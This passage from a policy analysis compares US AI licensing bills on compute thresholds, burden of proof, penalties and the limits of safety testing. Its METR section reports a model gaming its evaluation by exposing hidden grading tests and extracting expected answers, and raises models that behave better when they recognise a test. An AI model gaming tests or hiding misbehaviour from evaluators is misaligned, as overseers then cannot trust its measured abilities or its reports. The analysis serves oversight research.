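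Adding up the stages creates a problem for people who adapt someone else's model. S. 5616 treats anyone who "fine-tunes" a covered model as its developer. If a company published the weights of such a model, a student who adapted it over a weekend would have to run the government's evaluation before sharing the result. That could keep out new entrants, which the sponsors want to avoid. S. 2938 includes people who modify a system only if they do so "substantially," a word it doesn't define, and its fines start at $1 million a day regardless of the offender's size. The FRONTIER Act is unclear on whether adapting a model counts as having "trained" it, but a small company would at most face the basic duties.

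Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The same rule in a US bill would exempt the student but not a company that retrained the model on a large scale.

S. 5616 expressly includes models designed for biology, but only those trained with more than 10^26 operations, far more than biology models have used. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump revoked in 2025, set a reporting threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

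### What happens when training becomes more efficient

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold improvement per year. Their 95% interval was 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to a yearly improvement of between about 5 times and 1.8 times. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), by Ho and other coauthors, used benchmark scores instead and gave higher estimates, which were broadly consistent with the earlier ones but still very uncertain.

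If efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today will need 10^26 / r^t after t years. After one year, it will need about 3.3 x 10^25 operations if r is 3, or 1.7 x 10^25 if r is 6. In either case, a developer could reproduce the capability within a year and fall outside all three bills. By the FRONTIER Act's first two-year review, the capability would need about 1.1 x 10^25 operations (a ninth of the threshold) if r is 3, or 2.8 x 10^24 (a thirty-sixth) if r is 6.

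A lower threshold only delays the point at which a given capability is no longer covered. The 10^25 threshold in the Sanders-Casar bill would keep the same capability covered for about 25 months at the slower rate and 15 months at the faster one.

These rates may overstate how quickly small models catch up. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the measured improvement came from methods that help most at large scale, and that small models had progressed far more slowly than researchers assumed. If that also holds for dangerous skills, a fixed threshold would last longer than the simple calculation implies. The rates are also averages for general performance, and efficiency in writing malware or planning a lab experiment could improve faster or more slowly.

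### How many models would cross the line

Developers are using more compute to train new models, even as older capabilities require less, so the number of models above any fixed compute threshold grows. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 45 to 148 models above 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, with 90% confidence, and 103 to 306 above 10^25. The number of new models crossing each threshold each year would also rise. A 2025 Epoch AI forecast projected about 10 models above 10^26 by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030.

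The forecast range affects how much work a review office would have. If 60 models crossed the threshold in one year and each review took the full 90 days that S. 5616 allows, about 15 reviews would be open at any time, which seems manageable for a well-staffed agency. But the forecasts count foundation models, not every adapted version, and S. 5616 as written could add thousands of adapted versions to the workload.

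Kumar and Manning also tested a relative threshold, which covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. It would capture about 14 to 16 models a year through 2028, which would keep an agency's workload steady without action by Congress. But developers often keep their compute figures secret, so a company might not know whether its next model was covered. A relative threshold would also exclude a model once others used more than ten times its training compute, even if it could still help someone build a weapon.

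A fixed threshold can include a growing number of models that are no longer near the frontier while missing smaller ones that can do what frontier models did when Congress picked the number. Raising the threshold, as the FRONTIER Act allows, fixes only the first problem.

### The arguments over compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the main case for using training compute to decide which models to cover. Compute correlates with capabilities, developers can estimate it before training, and outsiders can verify it. No other single measure has all of these advantages. But the paper calls compute an imperfect proxy for risk and recommends it only as a first filter. Models above the threshold would be examined more closely, and the results would determine which precautions they need.

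By that standard, S. 5616 and S. 2938 use compute sensibly, because crossing the threshold leads to testing. The Sanders-Casar pause does not, because it would halt work on a system because of its compute alone, even if the system were harmless.

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that compute thresholds are shortsighted and will probably fail to reduce risk. Her main point is that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly. Smaller models regularly outperform larger ones from a year or two earlier. Developers can also improve a finished model by giving it tools or more time to reason, without adding to its training compute. She suggested thresholds that adjust over time and an index that combines several measures of risk.

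DeepSeek's R1 model is evidence for her argument. The Chinese company released R1 in January 2025 and reported that it roughly matched o1, then OpenAI's leading reasoning model, in mathematics and programming. By the rule of thumb, training R1's base model took about 3.3 x 10^24 operations, about a thirtieth of the threshold in the American bills.

Hooker's evidence is strong against using compute to measure danger, but weaker against using it as a filter. A filter that misses some dangerous models can still be useful if it catches the first model with each new dangerous capability, because officials then have a warning and some time before cheaper versions appear. It fails if the first such model comes from a developer below the compute threshold.

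### Regulating the company instead

In a Carnegie Endowment paper, the policy analyst Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating large developers using a threshold for the company, such as its yearly spending on AI research and development, instead of one for the model. They argue that much of the risk comes from what a company does as a whole, including how it protects its research secrets and uses its models internally. A company also can't avoid such a rule by training a slightly smaller model.

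The FRONTIER Act uses compute to determine whether a developer has any duties, and revenue and spending to determine how many. Its weakness is that a developer must pass both the revenue test and the spending test to count as large. Safe Superintelligence, for example, announced at its launch in 2024 that it would release no product before it had built superintelligence. A company like that could spend $20 billion, earn almost nothing and remain in the lowest tier. It would have to report serious incidents, but it wouldn't need a safety framework, an annual audit or an assessor. Dropping the revenue test would close this gap without affecting small companies, since none of them spends $1 billion on AI in three years.

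The bill counts the revenue and spending of a developer's affiliates, so that a rich parent company can't avoid coverage by putting its lab in a small subsidiary. But it defines affiliates as companies linked "through an intermediary", which, read literally, excludes a lab that its parent owns directly. A court would probably disregard this drafting error, but Congress could fix it by adding "directly or".

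The June draft left a different gap by exempting every developer with revenue of $50 million or less. The Future of Privacy Forum pointed out that the state laws, by contrast, apply a revenue test only to their heavier duties. The July bill takes the states' approach.

### Three difficult cases

Distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, so the small model gains some of the larger one's abilities with much less compute. The table shows how the main rules would treat distilled models, open-weight releases and models that a company uses only internally.

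| Rule | Distilled model below 10^26 | Open-weight release | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 5616 | Outside | Covered | Security and testing standards, but no review |
| S. 2938 | Outside | Covered | Officials may request information |
| FRONTIER Act | Outside, even at a very large company | Covered | Covered, with risk summaries from large developers |
| S. 5061 | Covered if it has a listed capability | Covered | No early access for the NSA |
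| Center for AI Policy, 2024 draft | Depends on its level of concern | Covered, with conditions that most high-concern models couldn't meet | Permits for training and for holding weights |
| Spending test for companies | Covered if the company is large | Covered if the company is large | Covered if the company is large |

Under the FRONTIER Act, a company's safety framework has to cover only its frontier models, so it can leave out a distilled model that falls below the threshold. This is surprising, because the largest developers under the Act would already have assessors. A company could distill its most dangerous model into a cheaper product and publish no report on that product. New York's legislature tried to prevent this in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Congress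 could copy that provision, though it wouldn't help if a foreign company did the distilling.

The FRONTIER Act lists "releasing a model weight" as an example of a substantial modification, so a company that had sold access to a model for months would need a new report before or when it published the weights.

A company test handles internal use best because it applies regardless of a model's size or whether it has customers. Lau and colleagues reported that Trahan's revision includes audits of work on self-improving AI, which would be a step toward that approach. But a company test doesn't cover a small firm that distills a dangerous model from a competitor's model.

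### What evidence would settle the choice

The most useful evidence would come from testing models on both sides of the threshold. Officials could give the same biology and hacking tests every year to new models trained with 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 operations. If the smaller models took three or four years to match the large ones, a fixed compute threshold would work tolerably well with occasional changes. If they took only one year, Congress would do better to decide which models to cover by their capabilities or by company size.

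The purpose of S. 2938 is to base regulation on "empirical testing", but its program would test only systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Energy Department could therefore learn that some of those systems are harmless, but not that smaller ones are dangerous. The department or CAISI could fill this gap at little cost by testing smaller open-weight models, which anyone can download.

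To choose between model rules and company rules, Congress would also need to know who reaches a dangerous capability first. If only companies spending billions get there first, a spending test would cover them without disputes over how to count operations. If small companies get there independently, a spending test would not cover them, and officials would need a list of capabilities like the one in S. 5061. Incident reports would help show how much internal use matters. If other serious incidents resemble the attack on Hugging Face, which involved unreleased models, a rule that applies only from release will start too late, whatever threshold it uses.

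## Who must prove what before a model is released

Suppose a company trains a chatbot with 10^27 operations, ten times the usual threshold. The company takes in $47 billion a year and exceeds every size limit in the bills. Its tests for biological misuse are inconclusive. Novices who used the model scored higher on a written biology task than novices who used a search engine, but the study was small, and nobody checked whether the higher scores would carry over to laboratory work. The company wants to start selling access to the model on the day the tests end.

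Better tests might eventually show whether a model is safe, but the proposals differ most on what happens until then. The uncertainty could keep the model off the market under the Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft, while the company could sell it under most of the other texts.

### What a burden of proof includes

A law on releasing AI models has to settle four things:

- who produces the evidence
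- who has to persuade whom
- how strong the proof must be
- what happens if the decision-maker is undecided or never answers

A law can require a developer to test a model without imposing the much heavier burden of proving that it is safe. Under Romney's S. 5616, for example, the developer has to run the evaluation, but the Under Secretary has to find that the model is too risky before prohibiting it.

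Under Hawley and Blumenthal's S. 2938, federal testers produce much of the evidence from materials the developer provides, and no one bears the burden of persuasion. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer, its auditor and its assessor supply the evidence, but the Secretary of Commerce must justify suspending a model.

The 2024 draft puts all four burdens on the developer. As Mowshowitz describes it, a model needs permits if it is at or near the frontier and therefore poses threats that are "not yet fully understood". Because uncertainty is a reason to require a permit, the company in the example would need one even if its biology tests had gone well.

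### The same model under each text

In the table, day one is the day the company's own tests end. Parentheses mark points that are still undefined.

| Text | Could the company sell on day one? | Who must act to stop the model | What they must find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy, 2024 draft | No, it needs a permit first | Nobody | Nothing. The developer must persuade a panel (passing score undefined) |
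| S. 5616 | Yes, after running the evaluation and notifying Commerce (regulations could add a wait) | Under Secretary of Commerce | "Insufficiently mitigated" risk to national security (rubrics not yet written) |
| S. 2938 | Yes, if it has joined the program and answered every request | No official could under this bill | No test result would be enough |
| AI Safety Board bill | No, unless the board has already had access for 45 days | The board | Violation of a standard (standards not yet written) |
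| FRONTIER Act, July bill | Yes, if it publishes a report on the model | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk, supported by "adequate evidence" (undefined) |
| FRONTIER Act, November outline | Yes | Commerce Department officials | A problem that needs correcting, even without an imminent catastrophe (legal wording unpublished) |
| Anthropic's draft | Yes, unless a judge has suspended the model | A federal judge | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people |
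| Voluntary review | Yes | Commerce, if export control law allows it | No published standard |

The Sanders-Casar bill isn't in the table, but its pause would keep the model off the market too.

Under the 2024 draft, an inconclusive biology test wouldn't automatically disqualify an applicant. The panel would score many factors, so a company could presumably offset a poor result on one with good results on others. Mowshowitz objected to officials granting a permit just because an applicant had met seven criteria out of ten. His objection is especially strong for biological weapons, since good protection against theft doesn't make a model less useful to a terrorist who is already a customer.

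Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, whether a company could legally sell a model after inconclusive tests could depend on what the company had promised. The U.S. House of Representatives text requires a large developer to comply with its own safety framework, which must explain how the developer uses test results to decide whether to release a model. The sale would be illegal if the company had promised to sell only models that tests had cleared, but legal if it had promised to hold back only models that tests had shown to be dangerous. The company would in effect choose its own burden of proof. The Under Secretary could prevent this by including a rule on inconclusive tests in the minimum requirements for frameworks.

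The public might at least learn about the uncertainty from the company's report on the model, although the company could redact details to protect public safety.

The voluntary review might miss the model altogether if officials still select models by their hacking ability, as the June order does.

### How strong the proof must be

Officials who want to suspend a model have to prove that a risk exists, and they may have strong evidence of a small risk or weak evidence of a large one. If testers were confident that a model gave a terrorist group a 3% chance of carrying out an attack the group couldn't otherwise have attempted, that would be strong evidence of a small risk. The evidence would be weak if the tests left open whether the model added any risk at all.

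The FRONTIER Act covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The Act doesn't define "material", but a court might well consider the 3% chance material. Anthropic's draft uses the same two figures, so it differs from the Act more in who decides than in how large the danger must be.

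At a hearing on a suspension, the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes this as the burden of "justifying the order", but doesn't explain how much evidence is enough. If the evidence must show that the danger is more likely than not, the Secretary would lose with the evenly balanced tests in the example. But in federal contracting rules, "adequate evidence" for suspending a contractor means only enough information to support a reasonable belief. If a court borrowed that meaning, the Secretary might win with the same tests.

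The Act also requires a technical assessment before a final order, but only if the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks. Nothing requires the Secretary to publish any, so a Secretary who published none would have less to prove, which seems the wrong incentive. Congress could fix this by setting a deadline for publishing the methods.

S. 5616 leaves the standard of proof to its rubrics. The Under Secretary must decide whether the developer "has sufficiently mitigated" the risks, and a rubric could treat inconclusive tests as a sign that it hasn't. That would shift much of the burden of proof to developers without any change in the law. A later Under Secretary might be able to shift it back by rewriting the rubric.

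The result also depends on what testers compare the model with. The baseline in S. 5616 may include help from smaller AI models. If the comparison group in the example had used both a search engine and smaller models, the difference between the groups might have disappeared.

The FRONTIER Act excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model", so a company couldn't claim this exclusion by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answers. But the Act's definition of weapons assistance covers only help that is "not publicly available", and the company could argue that anything a free chatbot offers is publicly available. Congress would need to clarify whether help from other models counts as publicly available, because several models may offer similar help by the time officials test a new one.

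### If officials don't decide

Officials may miss a deadline because they have too few staff or can't agree. If the panels in the 2024 draft miss their 60-day deadline, the developer presumably still has no permit, whereas S. 5616 lets a developer keep selling if it hears nothing.

After a prohibition under S. 5616, however, delay hurts the developer. The bill sets no end date for a prohibition and doesn't lift it if officials miss the deadline for a second review or an appeal to the Secretary. It also provides no appeal to a court. A single decision by the Under Secretary therefore shifts the burden to the developer, who must persuade officials to reverse it.

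Under the FRONTIER Act, a suspension ends unless officials keep justifying it. If the company in the example requested a hearing on the tenth day of a provisional order, the Secretary would have until day 40 to decide and until day 45 to issue a final order. If it asked on the first day and the Secretary took the full 30 days to decide, the provisional order would lapse on day 38. A Secretary who never ruled on the request couldn't issue a final order, and the company could resume sales after day 45. A final order issued on day 45 would last until day 135 unless the Secretary renewed it.

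The 45-day limit protects a company from officials who suspend a model and then neglect the case, but it also gives the company little reason to hurry. The Secretary might arrange a larger biology study during that time. If the study were still inconclusive on day 45, an honest Secretary might have to let the model back on the market, so the company would gain from a slow study. The Under Secretary could order another assessment, but that wouldn't make the company volunteer a better experiment.

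The company would have other ways to challenge a suspension under the FRONTIER Act. It could ask the Secretary to lift the order, and the Secretary would have to answer within 14 days. The Secretary must lift the order if the company has met its conditions or the danger has passed, but the Act doesn't specify who has to prove either. If the company sued over a final order, the court would have to set a schedule within 10 days, and the company could appeal the judgment within 30 days. The order would stay in force during the case unless the court paused it.

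S. 2938 provides no appeal, which matters less because the Energy Department can't reject a model over its test results. But if a developer considered a demand for its training data unnecessary, the bill would give it no procedure for contesting the demand, and it would have to comply or risk a fine.

### What a violation would cost

Annual revenue of $47 billion is about $129 million a day. The table compares the daily fines with that amount.

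| Text and violation | Fine per day | Share of daily revenue | Prison |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 5616, any violation | Up to $1 million | Up to 0.8% | Up to 10 years for knowingly releasing a prohibited model |
| S. 2938, failing to take part, or releasing a model anyway | At least $1 million, with no maximum | At least 0.8% | None |
| FRONTIER Act, failing to register | $10,000 | 0.008% | None |
| FRONTIER Act, violating the rules on frameworks, reports or assessments | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to 0.8% | None |
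| FRONTIER Act, defying an emergency order | Up to $10 million per violation | Up to 7.8% | Up to 10 years if willful |

The million-dollar figure is a maximum in S. 5616 but a minimum in S. 2938, under which a court could impose a much larger fine. A company fined the S. 2938 minimum for 100 days would owe $100 million, which is less than one day of its revenue. The fine for failing to register under the FRONTIER Act equals about seven seconds of revenue.

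Revenue from the new model alone is a better guide to whether a fine would deter the company. If the model brought in a tenth of total revenue, or about $12.9 million a day, the company could pay the minimum fine under S. 2938 and keep more than 90% of that revenue. Even a fine of $10 million a day would leave it almost $3 million, before the cost of running the model.

Flat fines are much harsher on small companies. The minimum fine in S. 2938 is $1 million a day, more than seven times the daily revenue of a developer that takes in $50 million a year. Fines based on a share of revenue would avoid this. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover for providers of general-purpose models. For a company with about $47 billion in annual revenue, that would be up to $1.4 billion, which the minimum fine in S. 2938 would take almost four years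 to reach.

For a large company, prison terms and court orders probably matter more than these fines. If someone defied a FRONTIER emergency order, or was about to, the court would have to order compliance without asking whether the violation would cause irreparable harm. S. 5616 lets the Attorney General seek "appropriate relief", which could include a similar order. S. 2938 mentions only fines. A court might still order a company to stop selling, since the bill forbids deployment by a developer that hasn't complied. Congress could remove the doubt by adding an express power.

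### Which mistake costs more

Whoever decides whether a model can be released may mistakenly allow a dangerous one onto the market or keep a harmless one off it. The choice of a burden of proof depends mainly on how much harm each mistake would do.

Let *p* be the chance that releasing the model leads to a disaster, *H* the cost of that disaster, and *D* the cost of holding back a harmless model. Holding the model back is the better choice if *p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *D*, or equivalently if *p* > *D* / (*D* + *H*). If the model would bring in $12.9 million a day, a 90-day delay would cost about $1.16 billion in sales.

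| Cost of the disaster | Hold the model back if the chance exceeds |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | 54% |
| $100 billion | 1.1% |
| $1 trillion | 0.12% |

These figures are rough. Lost sales overstate the harm to customers who can use an older model meanwhile, but understate it for those who would have gained far more than they paid. The calculation also assumes that holding the model back would prevent the disaster, which it might not if a rival were selling a similar one.

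Still, the table shows why people who agree about the test results can disagree about the burden of proof. For a disaster just above the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion threshold, it seems reasonable to make the government prove its case. For an engineered pandemic, a chance of about one in 860 would justify waiting. If experts' estimates ranged from one in 10,000 to one in 20, the formula couldn't settle whether to wait, and the decision would depend on the rule for inconclusive evidence.

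Besides the risk of irreversible harm, incentives are a reason to put the burden of proof on developers. A company that can sell a model after inconclusive results has little reason to pay for a large, careful study that might find a problem. It would probably run that study if it needed good evidence before it could sell.

The main argument against this burden is that developers may be unable to meet it. Khan points out that OpenAI's 2026 blueprint relies on severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits whose methods don't yet exist. If no test can show that a model is safe, requiring proof either bans every frontier model or leaves officials to approve the ones they like. Officials may also be too cautious, because the public would blame them for an attack that used an approved model but would rarely notice patients whom a delayed model might have helped.

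Requiring the government to prove that a model is dangerous creates a similar problem, because companies hold most of the evidence and the harm might happen before officials have enough of it. Access rules and assessors reduce this problem, but officials still couldn't prove danger if the test results were unclear.

Congress could strengthen the incentive to test without making developers prove that their models are safe. It could set a minimum size and quality for biology studies and forbid a release until the developer had completed one. The government would still have to prove danger, but the developer couldn't benefit from testing carelessly. The company in the example would have to run a larger study with laboratory work, and it could sell the model if that study was also inconclusive.

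The case for making developers prove safety is strongest when they plan to publish a model's weights, because nobody can reverse a wrong decision to allow it. S. 5616, S. 2938 and the FRONTIER Act don't require stronger proof in that case. Congress could require the government to prove that a hosted model (one that stays on the developer's servers) is dangerous before stopping it, and require developers to provide strong evidence of safety before publishing weights. Developers of open models would object that they would face a heavier burden of proof while closed competitors could sell similar abilities immediately. The rule also wouldn't make hosted models safe, since a customer could use one to plan an attack before anyone thought to withdraw it.

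## Whether current tests can support a licensing decision

An official deciding whether a new model may go on sale would want to know what it can do, whether its safeguards work, and how much it would help someone who wanted to cause harm. Each question needs a different kind of test. Two careful studies from 2026 show how far test results still fall short of what the official would need.

### What the tests measure

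In a capability test, testers give a model tasks, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software, and record how many it completes. They often use a version without the usual safeguards, because a thief or a skilled attacker could get around them. Before relying on a low score, an official would need to know that the testers had given the model good tools and clear instructions. Otherwise the model might be able to do much more than its score suggests.

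In a safeguard test, people try to make the model help with something it should refuse. A licensing official would need to know how skilled the testers were, how long they tried, and whether they had the version that customers will use. A successful attack proves that the safeguards have a flaw, but testers can also miss flaws in the time they have. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, seems to be good at finding them. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable list multiple vulnerabilities that the institute found. Developers can repair those vulnerabilities, but the lists don't show how many others remain.

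A human-uplift trial compares people who use AI with people who don't, as the evaluation in Romney's S. 5616 would. To support a licensing decision, the trial would need enough participants to tell a real effect from luck, tasks that resemble the actual work, and participants with roughly the skills of likely attackers.

Even a perfect set of tests wouldn't give the probability of a disaster, which also depends on how many people want to cause one and what else might stop them.

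### A score that depends on how testers treat cheating

In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

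GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put code in its interim submissions that revealed the hidden tests used to grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

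| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. If METR discards the cheating attempts, the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, because that leaves no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust.

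It isn't obvious which treatment a regulator should choose. Counting a stolen answer as a failure seems fair, because the model hasn't shown that it can do the task. But breaking into a hidden test suite is itself a hacking skill, and a regulator worried about hacking wouldn't want it to lower the model's score. If the law set a limit of 24 hours, the model would be below it with METR's usual method and above it with either of the others. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so even a fixed scoring rule wouldn't make the result stable.

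METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research and didn't meet OpenAI's own "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This reasoning is reasonable for a model that follows the trend, but it would give the wrong answer for a model that suddenly broke from it, which is when a licensing system would matter most.

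Models can sometimes recognize a test and may then behave better than they would in ordinary use. METR was partly reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. It would worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to hide its misbehavior. METR says testers can't rule this out in a traditional pre-release evaluation because doing so would require deep access to the company's internal systems. This is an argument for the FRONTIER Act's year-round assessors over the 21 days of access in Warner's S. 5061.

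METR also needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams before it could publish its report. METR understood this review to be a check for confidential information and says the review changed none of its conclusions, but METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that AI safety claims still rely entirely on tests that companies run themselves or on testers they select. "Entirely" is too strong given the British institute, though the institute also lacks regulatory powers.

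### The trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on biology. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so the trial measured what the models could contribute if their safeguards failed.

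Participants worked alone on tasks that resemble parts of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Staff graded the samples without knowing which group each came from.

Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). Nine successes are too few to tell whether AI made a difference. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Given the 6.6% rate without AI, that interval is consistent with AI cutting a novice's chance of success to under 2% or raising it to about 17%.

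Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to succeed, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, they estimate the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the usual formula, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would need about 320 people per group, roughly four times as many as this one had.

The other results suggest that AI helped a little. In the AI group, 68.8% grew cells successfully, against 55.3% in the other group, a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They ran this analysis after the trial because so few people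 had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than a planned analysis.

Suppose a law forbade the release of any model that doubled a novice's chance of success. The estimate of 1.4 is under the limit, but the interval includes 2, so the trial wouldn't show whether the models complied. The outcome would then depend on who had the burden of proof under the law.

The trial also casts doubt on cheaper written tests. An official who had relied on them alone would probably have overestimated the danger from the models of mid-2025. Leading models beat experts on written questions about laboratory protocols and troubleshooting, yet they gave the novices in this trial little help. The models often recommended wrong DNA sequences or reagents, and a beginner may not recognize a bad answer. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

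It is harder to judge how the trial compares with a real attempt. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory, didn't have to obtain materials and worked on some simplified tasks, which would all make success easier. But they couldn't study at home and had only four hours of training in using AI. A patient attacker with some scientific background might get much more help from the same models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, partly because newer tools make fewer mistakes with genetic sequences.

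Timing is another problem for a licensing office. The paper appeared almost six months after the last session, and by then the models studied were no longer the newest. The laboratory work alone took eight weeks, longer than the 45 days of access in the AI Safety Board bill. The study would fit into the 90-day review in S. 5616 only if officials could recruit the participants and analyze the results in the remaining five weeks.

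### How many tests would show that a failure is rare

Suppose testers want to show that a model almost never gives dangerous help. They try *n* times, and it refuses every time. If the true chance of failure on each try is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tries is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 95% confidence, the highest failure rate still compatible with the result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

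(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

When *p* is small, the left side is close to e^(−*pn*). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so *p* is about 3/*n*. A single failure during the test raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*.

| Failure rate the testers want to rule out | Tries needed with no failures | Tries needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
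| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 |

A perfect record on 100 tasks, about the number METR uses, would show only that the failure rate is probably below 3%. Showing that the rate is probably below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a failure. Software can send a model that many prompts, but nobody can run a laboratory trial with 30,000 novices. Even 1 in 10,000 isn't a very low rate for a popular product, because a model that failed that often would help with about 100 of every million dangerous requests.

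The calculation also assumes that the tries are independent, which they rarely are. Testers usually start with a limited number of ideas and vary the wording. If a model refuses one version of a request, it will probably refuse the next, so the second result adds little information. Suppose 30,000 prompts consist of 300 ideas in 100 versions each, and the results for versions of the same idea have a correlation of 0.5. The standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + 99 × 0.5, or 50.5, leaving the equivalent of about 594 independent tries. That is enough to rule out a failure rate of about 1 in 200, but not 1 in 10,000.

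Attackers search for prompts that work instead of choosing them at random, and they may share what they find. Once a reliable jailbreak is public, the failure rate for people who use it could be close to 100%, however rare failures were in the test. If the developer updates the model, the failure count from the earlier test no longer strictly applies.

Testing a model on more prompts therefore can't show that it meets a limit like the 1 in 100,000 that Wasil and colleagues used as an example. Their limit was on the chance of a catastrophe, so a developer would also have to estimate how often a bad answer leads to one.

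### Wait for better tests, or refuse releases until they exist?

People draw opposite conclusions from the weakness of the tests. Some conclude that Congress should wait. A license based on METR's estimate would depend on an arbitrary choice about scoring, yet customers might take the license as official proof that a model was safe. A strict rule based on the written biology tests of 2025 could have blocked models that gave novices little help in the laboratory.

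The other conclusion is that no company should release a frontier model until it can test the model properly. Nobody has shown that the newest models are harmless, and test results for mid-2025 models are weak evidence about newer ones. Waiting to impose this rule would also give companies little reason to pay for better tests.

Refusing to allow releases "until tests improve" could become a permanent ban unless the law specified what evidence would be enough. The wait could also be indefinite because developers release new models faster than researchers can finish trials on the old ones.

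Current tests are better at finding danger than at proving safety. If one demonstration that other testers can repeat shows that a model will write working malware, officials could reasonably require a repair or suspend the model, whereas even thousands of refusals don't show that it is safe. This favors giving officials the power to stop a model or set conditions on its release over having them certify it as safe. Tests can also justify an approval if a model falls far short of a dangerous level even when testers remove its safeguards and give it good tools. They are least useful for models close to that level, where the exact score would matter.

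### How the bills would improve the tests

S. 2938 goes further than the other bills in requiring research on testing. The Energy Department would have to give Congress a yearly plan that recommends standards and analyzes traits such as self-replication and automated AI development, which have no accepted tests. But the Senate text authorizes no money for this work, so the department would have to pay for it from its existing budget unless Congress provided more.

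The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, which covers the June draft, lists $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, plus fees from assessors and large developers. It also describes a testbed program in which national laboratories, companies and federal scientists would develop reproducible automated tests, with priority for security flaws. Automated tests work well for hacking ability because a computer can check whether an attack worked. They would help less with biology, where the result depends on what people manage to do in a laboratory.

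The FRONTIER Act leaves much of the work to private assessors, who would propose their own benchmarks and explain how they would keep them current. The House text also has the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for assessments and create procedures for forming expert panels on particular risks to advise on licenses. Competition among assessors might produce better tests than a single official method would, but it might also produce results that nobody can compare. An assessor with a good method would also have a commercial reason to keep it from rivals.

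The deadlines for this work, 180 days in the FRONTIER Act and a year in S. 5616, look optimistic. Defining which cyber incidents companies must report should be easier than measuring how much a chatbot helps a terrorist. Yet Khan points out that the government still has no settled definition four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022.

### Whether CAISI could do the work

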